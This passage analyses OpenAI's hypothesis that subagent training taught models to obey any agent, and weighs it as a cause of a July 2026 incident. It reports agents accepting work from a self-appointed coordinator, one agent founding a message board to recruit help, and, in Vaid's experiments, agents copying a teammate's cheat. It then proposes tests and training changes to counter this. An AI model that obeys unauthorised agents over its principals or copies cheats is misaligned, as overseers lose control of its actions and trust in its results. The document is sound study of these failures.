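OpenAI suspects that models trained to work as subagents learned to defer to other agents, and that this might also have contributed to the incident of July 2026.

The explanation is plausible. During such training, a subagent earns reward by completing assignments from an orchestrator. If every assignment comes from a legitimate orchestrator, a model that obeys any agent scores as well as one that first checks who has authority. The two models behave differently only when an agent without authority gives instructions.

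Some of the behavior in July fits this account, since many agents accepted work from a self-appointed coordinator. But deference better explains how the activity spread than how it began, because the agent that founded the main message board was not following another agent when it asked for help. Only a quarter of the agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues analyzed mentioned an assignment or a division of labor.

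Other causes could produce similar behavior. In Vaid's experiments, for example, agents copied a teammate's cheat without being told to. The July agents were persistent and faced impossible tasks, which gave them a strong reason to accept help from anyone. Subagent training is therefore a reasonable partial explanation, but we don't know how much of the effect it explains.

To test OpenAI's explanation directly, researchers could take two copies of one model, give only one subagent training, and show both the same messages from an agent with no authority. If the trained copy obeyed much more often, that would strongly support the explanation. Developers could also change the training so that one assignment in 20 came from an agent without authority and the subagent earned reward for refusing it. A model that obeyed everyone would then lose reward on 5% of its tasks. Kimi's developers kept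 subagents fixed while training the orchestrator, which avoids rewarding subagents for obedience at that stage but does not teach them to refuse an improper assignment.
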